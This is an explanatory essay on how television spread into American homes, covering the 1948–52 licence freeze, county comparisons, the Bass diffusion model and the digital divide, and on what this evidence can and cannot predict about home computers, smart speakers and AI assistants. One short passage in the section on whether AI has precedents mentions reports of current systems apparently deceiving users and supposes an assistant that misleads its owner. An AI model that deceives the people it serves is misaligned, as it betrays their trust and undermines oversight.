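# What television's spread into homes can predict about home computers, connected devices and household AI

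## How television reached the home, and the devices that followed

About 172,000 American households owned a television in 1948, fewer than one in two hundred. By 1960 nearly 46 million did, close to nine in ten. Researchers have since measured how television affected people's time, family life, politics, schooling and spending. Forecasters return to that evidence whenever a new device enters the home: first the computer, then the internet connection, and now speakers, cameras and assistants that run on artificial intelligence (AI). The evidence is as good as it is partly because American regulation happened to give some places television years before others.

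### Prototypes, war and freeze

The technology is much older than the boom. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Gentzkow dates the first workable receivers to the early 1920s and the first public demonstration to 1923. By 1931, eighteen experimental stations were operating in four American cities. Sets went on sale in 1938, and a year later fourteen companies were offering them. On 1 July 1941, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses American broadcasters, opened television to full commercial service.

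Less than a year later the government banned the construction of new stations to save materials for the war. Fewer than 20,000 sets were in use during the war. Television grew rapidly afterwards, and Gentzkow lists several conditions that made this possible. Networks and programme formats already existed from radio, cameras had improved during the war, factories had spare assembly-line capacity, and households had savings that rationing had kept them from spending. The FCC issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948.

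Two stations on the same channel interfere with each other unless they are far enough apart. The FCC required 200 miles between such stations in 1945 and cut this to 150 in 1948, according to *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2023). Hearings in 1948 produced evidence that the whole channel plan rested on doubtful engineering. On 30 September that year, the FCC stopped acting on applications for new stations, according to its *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953). This "freeze" was meant to last a few months, according to Time's news item *TV Thaw* (1952), but it lasted three and a half years while officials and the industry dealt with colour, wartime scarcities and a shortage of channels. It ended on 11 April 1952 with a plan that added 70 channels to the existing 12 and made room for more than 2,000 stations. Between July and early November that year, the FCC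 authorised 98 new stations.

The freeze held back new stations, but people within range of existing ones still bought sets in large numbers, while people out of range waited. In the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*, the number of households with television rises from 172,000 in 1948 to 15.3 million in 1952, although the FCC had authorised only 108 stations by the time it lifted the freeze. Nationally, the Nielsen estimates in TVB's *National Television Penetration Trends* (2022) put ownership at 9.0 percent of homes in 1950, 64.5 percent in 1955 and 87.1 percent in 1960.

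### After the first set

Households went on to add second sets, colour and cable. The number of homes with more than one set more than tripled between 1960 and 1970, and by 1995 the average home had 2.3 sets. Colour spread slowly at first. RCA began making its first colour model in March 1954, priced it at $1,000 and initially built about 5,000, according to the Census Bureau's *50th Anniversary of 'Wonderful World of Color' TV* (2004). Fewer than 1 percent of television homes had colour in 1960, but more than half did by 1972. Cable, which carries the signal by wire instead of over the air, spread even more slowly, from 14,000 subscribing households in 1952 to 4.5 million in 1970, only 7.6 percent of American homes. Gentzkow reports that daily viewing per household rose from four and a half hours in 1950 to more than six by 1975.

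Elsewhere the first broadcast sometimes came decades later, and politics could matter more than money. South Africa was the most industrialised country in Africa, but its apartheid government delayed television from the 1950s onward because it wanted to control information and feared for the social order. The Conversation's *Propaganda machine to public good* (2026) credits the moon landing of July 1969, which South Africans could not watch, with turning public opinion against the ban. Broadcasts began on 5 January 1976, in Afrikaans and English only, and services for black viewers followed in 1982. Nixon's *The devil in the black box* counts more than 130 nations that already had television by 1976. Bhutan, which the press-freedom group RSF describes as one of the last countries to allow television, introduced it in June 1999. Rediff's *Bhutan gets Internet, TV in one go!* (1999) reported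 that the country launched a public internet service the same week.

Television's spread took about ten years or about eighty, depending on what one counts. American families mostly bought their first sets between 1948 and 1960. But that near-saturation came nearly four decades after the early prototypes, and colour, cable and the last national launches extend the process to the end of the century. The population's habits also changed more slowly than ownership did. An American who was thirty in 1950 had grown up with radio and went on voting, shopping and raising children for decades with habits formed before television. Someone born in 1955 probably never knew a home without it. Families had bought their first sets long before people who grew up with television outnumbered those who had not.

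### Comparing early and late places

People who choose a device, or use it heavily, tend to differ already from those who do not. This *self-selection* makes it misleading to measure television's effects by comparing heavy viewers with light viewers, or owners with non-owners, and the same problem recurs with every later device. If lonely people watch more television, a survey will show that heavy viewers are lonelier, whether or not watching makes anyone lonely. Statistical controls help only with the differences that the survey recorded.

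One way around this problem is a *natural experiment*, in which accident or regulation gives some places a technology earlier than similar places, so that researchers can estimate its effects. Phoenix got its licence before the freeze and its first commercial broadcast in December 1949, while Tucson, through no choice of its residents, had to wait until January 1953. The dates that Angelucci and colleagues collected show that the freeze separated other neighbouring cities in the same way. Television reached San Antonio in December 1949 but Austin in November 1952, and Omaha in August 1949 but Lincoln in February 1953.

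The order in which places got television was not random, though. Would-be broadcasters applied first where the audience was largest and richest. Gentzkow sorts nearly 3,000 counties by the date of their first station, and the averages look like this:

| First station | Counties | Urban population, 1950 | Income per head, 1959 | Finished high school, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1944 | 83 | 60.4% | $2,044 | 35.9% |
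| 1945–1951 | 1,052 | 31.6% | $1,391 | 27.0% |
| 1952 or later | 1,823 | 26.0% | $1,298 | 26.8% |

The pre-war counties are unlike the other two groups, which are fairly similar to each other apart from population and density. The freeze separated those two similar groups. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020), in an earlier version of their paper, make the same point about cities. The freeze began just as many mid-size markets were receiving licences, so whether a market got its licence before or after the freeze was close to chance.

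Geography also helps, because a big-city station reached roughly 100 miles, across counties that had little in common with the city. Chicago's signal covered Cook County, with 4,726 people per square mile, and Newton County, Indiana, with 27 per square mile and no urban population. A researcher can therefore compare Newton County with an equally rural county that happened to lie outside any early station's range.

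The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. Take two invented counties and count cinema tickets sold per resident per year.

| | 1948 | 1952 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early county (television from 1949) | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Late county (television from 1953) | 26 | 23 | −3 |

Anyone who looks only at 1952 sees a gap of one ticket and concludes that television hardly mattered. Anyone who looks only at the early county blames television for all eight lost tickets. But the late county lost three with no television at all, perhaps because families were moving to suburbs far from the cinemas, and the early county would presumably have lost about three as well. What remains is the estimate:

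(22 − 30) − (23 − 26) = −5 tickets per resident.

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without television, even if they started at different levels. If the early county's largest cinema burned down in 1950, the calculation would count that loss as an effect of television too. Across thousands of counties, such accidents mostly cancel out, unless they coincide with the dates on which stations opened.

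That last condition is the contested one, and researchers have ways to check it. Gentzkow found that a market's population and income together account for 69 percent of the variation in when it got television, and that after accounting for these, schooling, age, race and density do not significantly predict the date. Within some subgroups, such as the least urban third of counties, early and late places still differed measurably. Gentzkow concludes that comparing within such groups removes "much, but possibly not all" of the problem. Koenig, in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, also checks places that narrowly missed a station because of the freeze. If the method were picking up some other trend in places likely to get television, an apparent effect should show up there too, and Koenig found none.

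Even when everything works, this method misses some effects, mainly those that reach all places at once. Suppose film studios, fearing television, made fewer films for the whole country, and this reduced ticket sales in every county by two per resident. Television then caused two of the late county's drop of three, but the method subtracts all three, so it estimates an effect of five when the true effect is seven. It would also miss the effects of national politicians changing how they campaigned or national advertisers moving their budgets.

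The comparison also works only for a limited time, because once Tucson has television, it can no longer show what Phoenix would have been like without it. Some comparisons can run longer, since the last sizeable group of counties got television about ten years after the post-war boom began in the big cities. Even these will mostly miss an effect that takes thirty years to build up, unless researchers can follow people who were children on either side of the gap. The result is also an average for a whole place, so in a county where half the homes have a set, it understates the change in those homes. And it applies to the television of the early 1950s, which was black and white with a few channels.

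Bhutan had no such freeze, and its case shows why one is useful for research. Television and the internet started there together, so a before-and-after comparison for the country cannot separate their effects.

### The devices that followed

The home computer had no freeze either. It became a consumer product in 1977, when Apple, Commodore and Tandy each began selling a ready-assembled machine, and IBM's Personal Computer followed in 1981. Buyers needed money and interest but no local station, so the early owners selected themselves. Studies that compare children with and without a computer at home therefore have a weaker basis for comparison than the television studies did.

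Home internet access is closer to television in this respect. Households could dial in to online services over a telephone line in the 1980s, and the World Wide Web, public from 1991, gave ordinary people a reason to go online. Broadband, which is fast and always on, spread from around 2000. It needs suitable lines in the street, and companies built those in some districts years before others. Researchers can therefore compare early and late districts, much as they compare early and late counties for television, although neither the companies nor the first television stations chose where to start at random.

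A *connected device* is a household object that exchanges data over a network, such as a smart speaker, thermostat, camera or television. Rottinghaus, in *The Old is New Again in Tomorrow's Smart Homes*, traces the idea of a house full of them to post-war promises by General Electric, Monsanto and Frigidaire that machines would free housewives from housework. By the 1980s firms were selling such systems, but builders had to wire them into the walls and few people bought them. About 7,500 homes still run equipment from Unity Systems, the largest supplier at the time, in a United States with some 145 million housing units. Wireless networking has since let households add one device at a time without altering the building, and products such as the Nest thermostat of 2011 and Amazon's Echo speaker of 2014 spread that way.

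An *AI-enabled device* is a connected device that interprets speech, images or context with a learned model, which is software that has picked up patterns from many examples, and can converse or act on the result. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) names Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ as the two market leaders among home assistants. The speakers that Amazon (2026) announced on 28 October illustrate what these devices can currently do. A $99.99 Echo Dot can control lights, locks and thermostats directly. A $249.99 Echo Studio has a camera, and its assistant can recognise a cereal box and help reorder it, or explain the rules of a board game that someone holds up. Amazon says its new Alexa has "hundreds of millions" of users, a figure that counts customers, not households.

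These products are still changing. In July a free update gave Alexa+ wider control of household devices and new ways to pay (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa+ just got a major free update*). At the end of October, *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reported a large repair to Google's home assistant after a period of trouble. Three weeks later, *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* (Diaz, 2026) described a more conversational version in preparation for paying subscribers. Such updates will make it hard for later studies to compare early and late homes. The Phoenix stations have a first broadcast date, but a speaker bought one year may become a rather different device overnight the next year, without a new purchase.

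## The argument from television to newer devices

Forecasts that lean on television's history mostly have the same structure, whether or not the forecaster writes it out:

1. Television caused some effect, E.
2. It did so through a mechanism, M.
3. The new device works through M as well, under similar conditions.
4. Nothing about the new device pushes strongly the other way.
5. So the new device will probably cause E too.

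Someone might argue that films streamed to a home computer will empty the cinemas because television did. The claim about television needs evidence from a natural experiment, such as the licence freeze, and the argument fails if the only evidence is a survey of heavy viewers.

A comparison of counties can show that cinema ticket sales fell without showing why. Families may have stayed in because they had something to watch, or because they had spent their spare money on the set. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because if money was the reason, a cheap streaming service should hardly hurt cinemas. To test a mechanism, researchers can measure the steps in between or find a case where part of the mechanism is missing. Gentzkow cites a study of a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh, when residents lost their local papers but kept their televisions. They knew less about House candidates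 than similar people in a nearby county did, but just as much about the presidential race. That suggests newspapers were supplying local political knowledge that television did not.

An effect found under one set of conditions may not hold under another. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) compares areas with and without radio reception. While the Weimar government broadcast pro-government news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor and the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, the effect reversed. The receivers were the same, so anyone who had treated the earlier result as a fact about radio itself would have been wrong within a few years.

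The claim that no opposing influence exists is the hardest to support, because a good fit to the past cannot show that something is absent. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting*, reports that IBM's chairman predicted in 1984 that sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. Thirty years of growth supported the prediction, and the company hired more than 100,000 people because of it. Sales in 1994 were $64 billion. IBM's managers had assumed that neither the market nor the company would change.

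Doubts about the premises also add up faster than people tend to expect. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure of each of the four, and the doubts are independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The effect could still come about by some other route, so say it has a 90 percent chance if the premises all hold and a 30 percent chance if they don't:

0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55.

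That is better than the 30 percent the forecaster might have started from, but it is not much of a basis for confidence.

### Forecasting television from radio

In 1946 radio was the obvious precedent for television. It brought voices into the living room, advertisers paid for it, and the same networks were about to run both. A forecaster might have used radio's effect on voting to predict television's.

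*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) estimated radio's effect by comparing county turnout in elections for state governor around 1920, 1930 and 1940. Where radio ownership rose by ten percentage points more, turnout rose by about one point more. Votes cast rose from 25 to 37 per hundred inhabitants between about 1920 and 1940, and Strömberg attributes about eight of the extra twelve to radio. The effect was larger in rural counties, where many people had no daily newspaper. Governors also seem to have noticed the new audience. *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004) finds that counties with many listeners received more relief money, even after accounting for poverty and unemployment.

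This evidence is weaker than the television evidence, because radio had no freeze. People in some counties may have bought radios and voted more because they had become more interested in politics during the 1920s. American women had also only just won the vote nationally, and their turnout may have risen faster in some places than in others. Still, the result and its mechanism are plausible.

Gentzkow finds that television lowered turnout, most clearly in years without a presidential election. Nobody in 1946 had these estimates of radio's effect, but a forecaster who did would have expected television to raise turnout. Radio had raised it by informing people about candidates, especially people whom newspapers did not reach. Television would bring the same politicians into the same homes, now with pictures, and it would have been hard to see what might reduce turnout.

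Gentzkow tentatively suggests several reasons for the contrast. One is that people can read a newspaper while listening to the radio, but not very well while watching a screen. National figures fit this explanation, since newspaper circulation per head began to fall sharply when television arrived but shows no similar trend around radio's arrival. Radio also carried more politics. In 1950 and 1955 the radio networks scheduled about seven times as much regular news as the television networks. The evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes until 1963, and sport and weather took up twenty minutes of a local station's typical half hour of news. Finally, radio probably improved rural people's access to information more than television did. A farm family with no daily paper in 1925 gained a great deal from a radio. By 1950 most such families already had a radio, and television competed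 with it.

Gentzkow checks some of these steps against the 1952 national election survey. After adjustment for differences between people and places, residents of counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who intended to vote, those in counties with television were about 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate they planned to vote for. That last estimate is imprecise, and the survey's pre-election answers show no clear drop for Senate or governor candidates. Because the survey covers a single year, it also cannot rule out that these counties differed before television came. The results still fit the account in which television displaced better sources of local political news.

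A careful forecaster could probably have done better, though that is easy to think in hindsight. Anyone could have noticed in 1946 that watching television occupies the eyes. The shortage of news was harder to foresee, but by 1950 a forecaster could have counted the minutes of news in the schedule. The mistake was to compare the devices by how they looked in the living room instead of asking what people would stop doing and how much political news they would get in exchange. Even in 1999, Strömberg suggested that television might have helped poorer and less educated Americans win favourable policies in the 1960s by bringing more of them into the media audience. Gentzkow's 2006 findings on political knowledge make that harder to assume.

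### How the newer devices differ

A difference between television and a newer device may matter for one effect but not another. This table lists the differences most likely to invalidate an argument from television. The entries describe typical products, with many exceptions.

| | Television, 1950s | Networked home computer | Smart speaker, 2010s | AI assistant or robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way or two-way | One-way | Two-way | Two-way, short commands | Two-way, open conversation |
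| Shared or personal | Shared, usually one set | Shared at first, later mostly personal | Shared | Shared device, often with personal accounts |
| Who makes the content | Networks and stations | Companies and users | Music services, broadcasters, the manufacturer | A model composes much of it on request |
| Who pays | Household buys the set, advertisers fund programmes | Household pays for machine and connection, advertisers fund many sites | Household, with the maker often hoping for later sales | Household, often by subscription, and perhaps sellers |
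| Records the household | No | Yes, what people do online | Yes, spoken requests | Yes, speech and often images |
| Acts | No | On instruction, such as placing an order | On instruction, such as switching a light | Yes, including tasks of several steps; a robot also moves things |
| Changes after purchase | Hardly | Yes, with new software | Yes, remotely | Yes, often and sometimes substantially |

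Whether a device is one-way or two-way doesn't matter much for effects that depend only on hours of use, such as lost sleep. A person who talks to an assistant until one in the morning loses as much sleep as someone who watches a film until then. The television evidence on time is therefore relevant to newer devices, provided that people use them for long stretches without doing something else at the same time.

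People can cook, read or fold laundry while a smart speaker plays, as they can with radio. Radio is therefore a better precedent than television for any effect that depends on drawing people's eyes away from other things. That may change if the speaker has a screen.

Television's spread provides almost no evidence about other effects of newer devices. Television sets in the 1950s did not record families, place orders or unlock doors. Comparing counties that got television early with those that got it late therefore cannot show what happens to a household that knows a device is listening, and predicting how any of these functions will affect trust or arguments between family members requires other evidence.

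The row on who makes the content may matter most. Everyone watching a given channel in 1955 saw the same programme, which is partly why researchers can speak of "the effect of television" on a county. Two neighbours with the same AI assistant may get quite different material from it, so even a correct estimate for the average household could poorly predict the effect on either of them.

### Forecasting by structured analogy

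Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether analogies improve forecasts. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Experts relying on unaided judgement did little better than chance.

Green and Armstrong (2004) describe the procedure in the working version of *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes the similarities and differences, scores each case from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome it points to. The administrator then applies a fixed rule, taking the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast.

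| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Expert recalled only one case | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

In 22 cases experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those predictions were right, compared with 45 percent when the fixed rule was applied to the same experts' analogies. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues improved accuracy. But the 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could recall several cases may have known more about the subject.

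In a later test involving home technology, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two schemes in a European Union country. One scheme gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other offered parents training in internet safety with two months of broadband. Unaided experts missed the true figures by 95 percent on average, and those using a simpler form of structured analogies missed by 87 percent. But the analogies made forecasts worse for the share of students who would buy a laptop and the share of parents who would take up broadband. Five experts who pooled their analogies over dinner had an average error of 43 percent, but this was one group answering five questions.

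Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked how many of its objectives it would achieve. Students chose from five answers, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The correct answer was chosen by 22.6 percent of unaided students, 27.3 percent of students using analogies, and 57.1 percent of groups. About twelve students were right both with and without analogies, and the percentage rose because fewer took part in the second round, so this is hardly evidence that analogies helped individuals. Litsiou and colleagues also cite a review of ten comparisons in which structured analogies cut errors by an average of 40 percent.

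The method probably helps somewhat, and more when people use several cases. It is less clear how much it helps with television and AI, because these tests concerned decisions and projects with outcomes that someone could mark right or wrong. None of them involved predicting how a device would change family life over twenty years.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people without such a procedure find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. They give the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it partly by analogy with Milford Haven in Britain, which officials considered the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

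The same thing can happen with household devices. A critic of AI companions can compare them to television and talk about lost evenings, while a manufacturer can compare them to the washing machine and talk about saved labour. Sales forecasts have the same problem. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, describe how forecasters with no sales history for a new product can fit a growth curve to the sales of a similar, older product and apply it to the new one. But *An analogical approach to the long term forecasting of major new product* (1989) shows that new products follow a wide variety of curves, so the choice of older product can largely determine the forecast.

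A reasonable precaution is to list several precedents, and why each is similar to the new device, before looking up how they turned out. A forecaster in 1946 who listed cinema alongside radio would at least have considered one medium that people have to watch and that carries mostly entertainment.

### Whether AI has precedents

All this assumes that we can learn something about AI from older technologies. People who study AI disagree about that, and part of the disagreement is about speed.

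Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so faster discovery alone does not bring cures to patients at the same rate. They want people to study such bottlenecks and reform them where possible, not just cite them as reasons why little will change.

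The view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts AI, like electricity and the internet, as a "normal" technology, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. So someone can accept their position and still doubt that television is a good guide.

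On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that the original essay has serious flaws and is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with the AI forecaster Kokotajlo, who has described cases of current systems apparently deceiving their users. A television set could mislead people only by showing what a broadcaster sent. If a household system can converse, pursue a task and sometimes mislead its owner, much of what it does has no counterpart in the television evidence. Rapid improvement makes prediction harder still, because lessons from this year's system may not apply to next year's.

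Kapoor and colleagues also reject a stronger claim, which they call technological determinism. On this view, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will remove the bottlenecks, so past delays are no guide to future ones. A lot depends on whether AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in the team's first open-ended test. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which seems right because such results go out of date quickly.

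The case that bottlenecks will slow the spread of AI in the home is mixed. A family needs no clinical trial or board approval before it uses a new assistant, and a device it already owns can be updated overnight. But habits, budgets and disagreements between parents can still slow adoption, and a robot has to handle stairs and clutter.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because how fast AI spreads through society does not determine how it affects the people who have it. A slow change could still be unlike anything television caused, and a very capable assistant could still keep people up late, as television did. Arguments from television seem safest where an effect depends on limits people still have, such as the length of the day or a household's budget, and weakest where it would come from something no television could do.

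In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to predicting protein shapes, playing chess, translating text and matching photographs. Whether "AI" has a precedent is therefore too broad a question for a forecast about the home, and it helps to ask about a specific device instead. Radio is a fairly good precedent for a speaker that plays music on request, and the washing machine is probably the right comparison for a robot that folds laundry. For an assistant that talks every evening with someone who lives alone, television can help estimate what the time spent talking will displace, but it offers little evidence about the effects of the conversation.

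## Who gets a new device, and how fast

A device has to reach a home before it can change anything there, so forecasts about domestic life often begin with a *diffusion curve*, the share of households that own or use a technology, plotted over time. The curve is usually S-shaped. Television's curve rose slowly in the late 1940s and steeply in the early 1950s, then flattened as it approached nine homes in ten. The start of such a curve is a less reliable guide to the rest than it seems.

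### The Bass model

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed an equation for the curve and tested it on eleven household products. Some people buy a new product because of something outside their circle, such as an advertisement. Others buy it because people around them already have one. For someone who has not yet bought, the chance of buying next is

p + qF(t)

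where *p* is outside influence, *q* is the strength of imitation, and *F(t)* is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product at time *t*.

Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.50. At first nobody owns the product, and each eventual buyer has a 2 percent chance of buying it that year. Once half of them own it, the chance for each of the others is 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.5, or 27 percent. But only half of them are left to buy. If *m* is the number of people who will ever buy, then

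sales = m × (p + qF) × (1 − F).

The middle term grows as the product spreads and the last term shrinks, so sales rise, peak and fall. Sales peak when F = ½ − p/(2q), which is 48 percent in this case. A manufacturer's record year can therefore come while more than half of the eventual customers still have no set.

Bass applied this to colour television in 1966, when sales were booming. According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile that first ran in a magazine of Bass's own university, manufacturers had built capacity for 14 million sets. Bass forecast that sales would peak in 1968 at about seven million or slightly less, which angered some people on Wall Street. Other forecasters were more optimistic. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, with further growth possible after that. By mid-1967, TIME reported, about 1.3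 million unsold colour sets were in warehouses and stockrooms.

These are the numbers of colour sets, in millions, from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Television Receivers, Color and Monochrome, Assembled or Not Assembled* (1977):

| Year | Shipped by US producers | Imported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 1968 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 1969 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 1970 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
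| 1971 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| 1973 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

Bass got the year of the peak right and the level roughly right, which was much better than the industry did. But sales passed the 1968 figure in 1971 and were about 50% above it by 1973, partly because the model covers only first purchases, while the sales figures include replacements and second sets.

That can't be the full explanation, because most homes had not yet bought a first colour set. LaPadula's *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics*, a 1973 Bell Laboratories analysis, fitted a curve that puts colour in about 29 percent of homes at the start of 1969. If first purchases had peaked in 1968, Bass's formula would imply a final share of roughly 60 percent, but colour ended up in practically every home with a television.

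In LaPadula's alternative explanation of the curve for colour television, a household's chance of buying depends on the share of network programmes in colour and on the price of the cheapest set relative to the household's income. The fitted curve stayed within 30 percent of the ownership data while ownership grew more than a thousandfold, and it reproduced the slow growth from 1959 to 1963 and the revival around the time prices fell. The model leaves out imitation, and LaPadula found that adding the influence of peers improved the fit only slightly.

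Falling prices can produce much the same S-shaped adoption curve as imitation, because more households find the product worth the money as it gets cheaper. A good fit to the Bass model therefore does not show that people were copying their neighbours. Which explanation is right matters if prices stop falling, because imitation would keep sales growing and LaPadula's price mechanism might not.

### Two futures for the same early sales

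The final share is even harder to read from early sales than the mechanism. Take two invented devices. One will never get beyond 50 percent of homes and has p = 0.02 and q = 0.50. The other will reach 95 percent and has p = 0.011 and q = 0.43. In the first year, the low-ceiling device sells to 2 percent of its 50 eventual buyers per hundred homes, which is one home. In the second year, F is 1/50, so the chance of buying is 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.02, or 3 percent. There are 49 eventual buyers left, and about 1.5 of them buy. Repeating this step year after year for both devices gives these percentages of homes:

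| Year | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 52.2 |
| 12 | 47.5 | 72.3 |
| 15 | 49.7 | 89.3 |

For seven years the two curves stay within 0.3 percentage points of each other, too close for any ordinary survey to distinguish. By year fifteen, one device is in half of homes and the other is in nearly nine-tenths.

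The algebra shows why. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how to estimate p, q and m by multiplying out the sales equation. If Y is the number of people who have bought so far, sales are

pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y².

The first two terms can be nearly the same for a small market and a large one. Only the last term then distinguishes them, and it is tiny while Y is small. For the low-ceiling device in year three, it reduces sales by only 0.06 homes per hundred, out of about 2.1. A forecaster fitting the equation at that stage must estimate the ceiling from a quantity smaller than the errors in the data.

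Information other than past sales can help forecasters. *DIRECTV* describes a 1992 forecast for a satellite television service that had not yet launched. The forecasters used the Bass model but took its parameters partly from a survey of purchase intentions and partly from "guessing by analogy" with earlier products. They compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it quite good. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products that took longer to go from development to launch also tended to take longer to reach peak sales, and that using this pattern improved early forecasts. Forecasters still need to ask what might keep half the population from ever buying.

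### Television and the internet compared

*Complex Picture of Computer Use in the Home Emerges* (Papadakis, 2000) reported that the share of American households with internet access rose from 2 percent in 1994 to 26 percent in 1998. In 1998, 46.6 percent of white Americans owned a home computer, compared with 23.2 percent of African Americans, and the gap had grown by nearly seven points in four years. In the late 1990s, people called this gap the digital divide and disagreed about whether it would go away.

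A widening gap doesn't show whether a poorer group will eventually catch up. Suppose a richer group follows the 95 percent curve above and a poorer group follows the same curve five years later. The gap is 11 points in year five, 41 in year ten, 37 in year fifteen and 5 in year twenty. It grows quickly between years five and ten, even though both groups eventually reach the same level. But the poorer group might instead be on the 50 percent curve, and then most of the gap would be permanent.

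DiMaggio and Cohen, in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, tried to work out which it was by comparing the internet's spread from 1994 to 2001 with television's from 1948 to 1957. Their internet data come from Census Bureau surveys of more than 75,000 people each. The 1994 survey asked about owning a modem and the later ones about using the internet anywhere, so the data are not consistent.

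The television data are much worse. Three surveys of about 3,000 households each asked what large items people had bought in the previous year, so DiMaggio and Cohen had to add up purchases from 1948 to 1950 to estimate ownership. Their next data come from a 1957 survey that asked 1,688 people whether they ever watched television, so it also counted people who watched at a neighbour's. The comparison of groups therefore omits the years when most families bought their first set.

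Overall ownership figures for those years show that television had pulled ahead of the internet by the fourth year, when many places still had no signal. Television was in about 80 percent of homes by the end of the period, while DiMaggio and Cohen put the internet at around 60 percent in 2001, with growth slowing. The size of television's lead depends on the starting dates, though. They cite another researcher who counted from 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet and found that the two spread at similar rates.

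DiMaggio and Cohen compared groups using regressions that hold other recorded characteristics constant. The results are ratios of two groups' odds, where odds are the chance of having the technology divided by the chance of not having it. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| | Bought a television, 1948–50 | Watched television, 1957 | Used the internet, 1997 | Used the internet, 2001 |
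|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduate, against no high-school diploma | No clear difference | No clear difference | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Income 2.7 times as high | 2.5, falling to 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| White, against non-white (television) or Black (internet) | No clear difference | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Metropolitan, against rural | 3.6 to 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

The regressions use different controls, so only large differences across a row mean much. The difference for education is striking. College made no clear difference to whether a household bought a television, and DiMaggio and Cohen suspect that some graduates avoided it in the 1950s because everyone else was watching. College graduates had nearly ten times the odds of being online that people without a high-school diploma had, and the ratio hardly changed in four years.

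The effect of income is less clear. Income mattered a lot for television at first, when a set cost about $400, and less by 1950. But it still mattered in 1957, which surprised DiMaggio and Cohen. The income ratio for the internet rose between 1997 and 2001, as they had expected, but was no higher than television's. The evidence that income limited internet adoption more than television adoption is therefore fairly weak.

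Some gaps closed. In 1997 men were much more likely than women to be online, but by 2001 women were slightly more likely to be online than similar men.

### Fees, skill and social pressure

DiMaggio and Cohen give several reasons why television should spread faster and more evenly than the internet. One is that a family paid for a television once and then watched free. A typical set in 1951 cost $308, or about $2,200 in 2000 dollars. Fast internet service cost $20 to $60 a month, so the fees would add up to the price of that set in three to nine years, and then continue. A family can save up for a set or buy one second-hand, but it has to pay a monthly fee even when money is short. DiMaggio and Cohen point out that radio spread rapidly, while the telephone, with its monthly bill, took half a century to reach 90 percent of homes. Video recorders, which also had no monthly fee, overtook cable.

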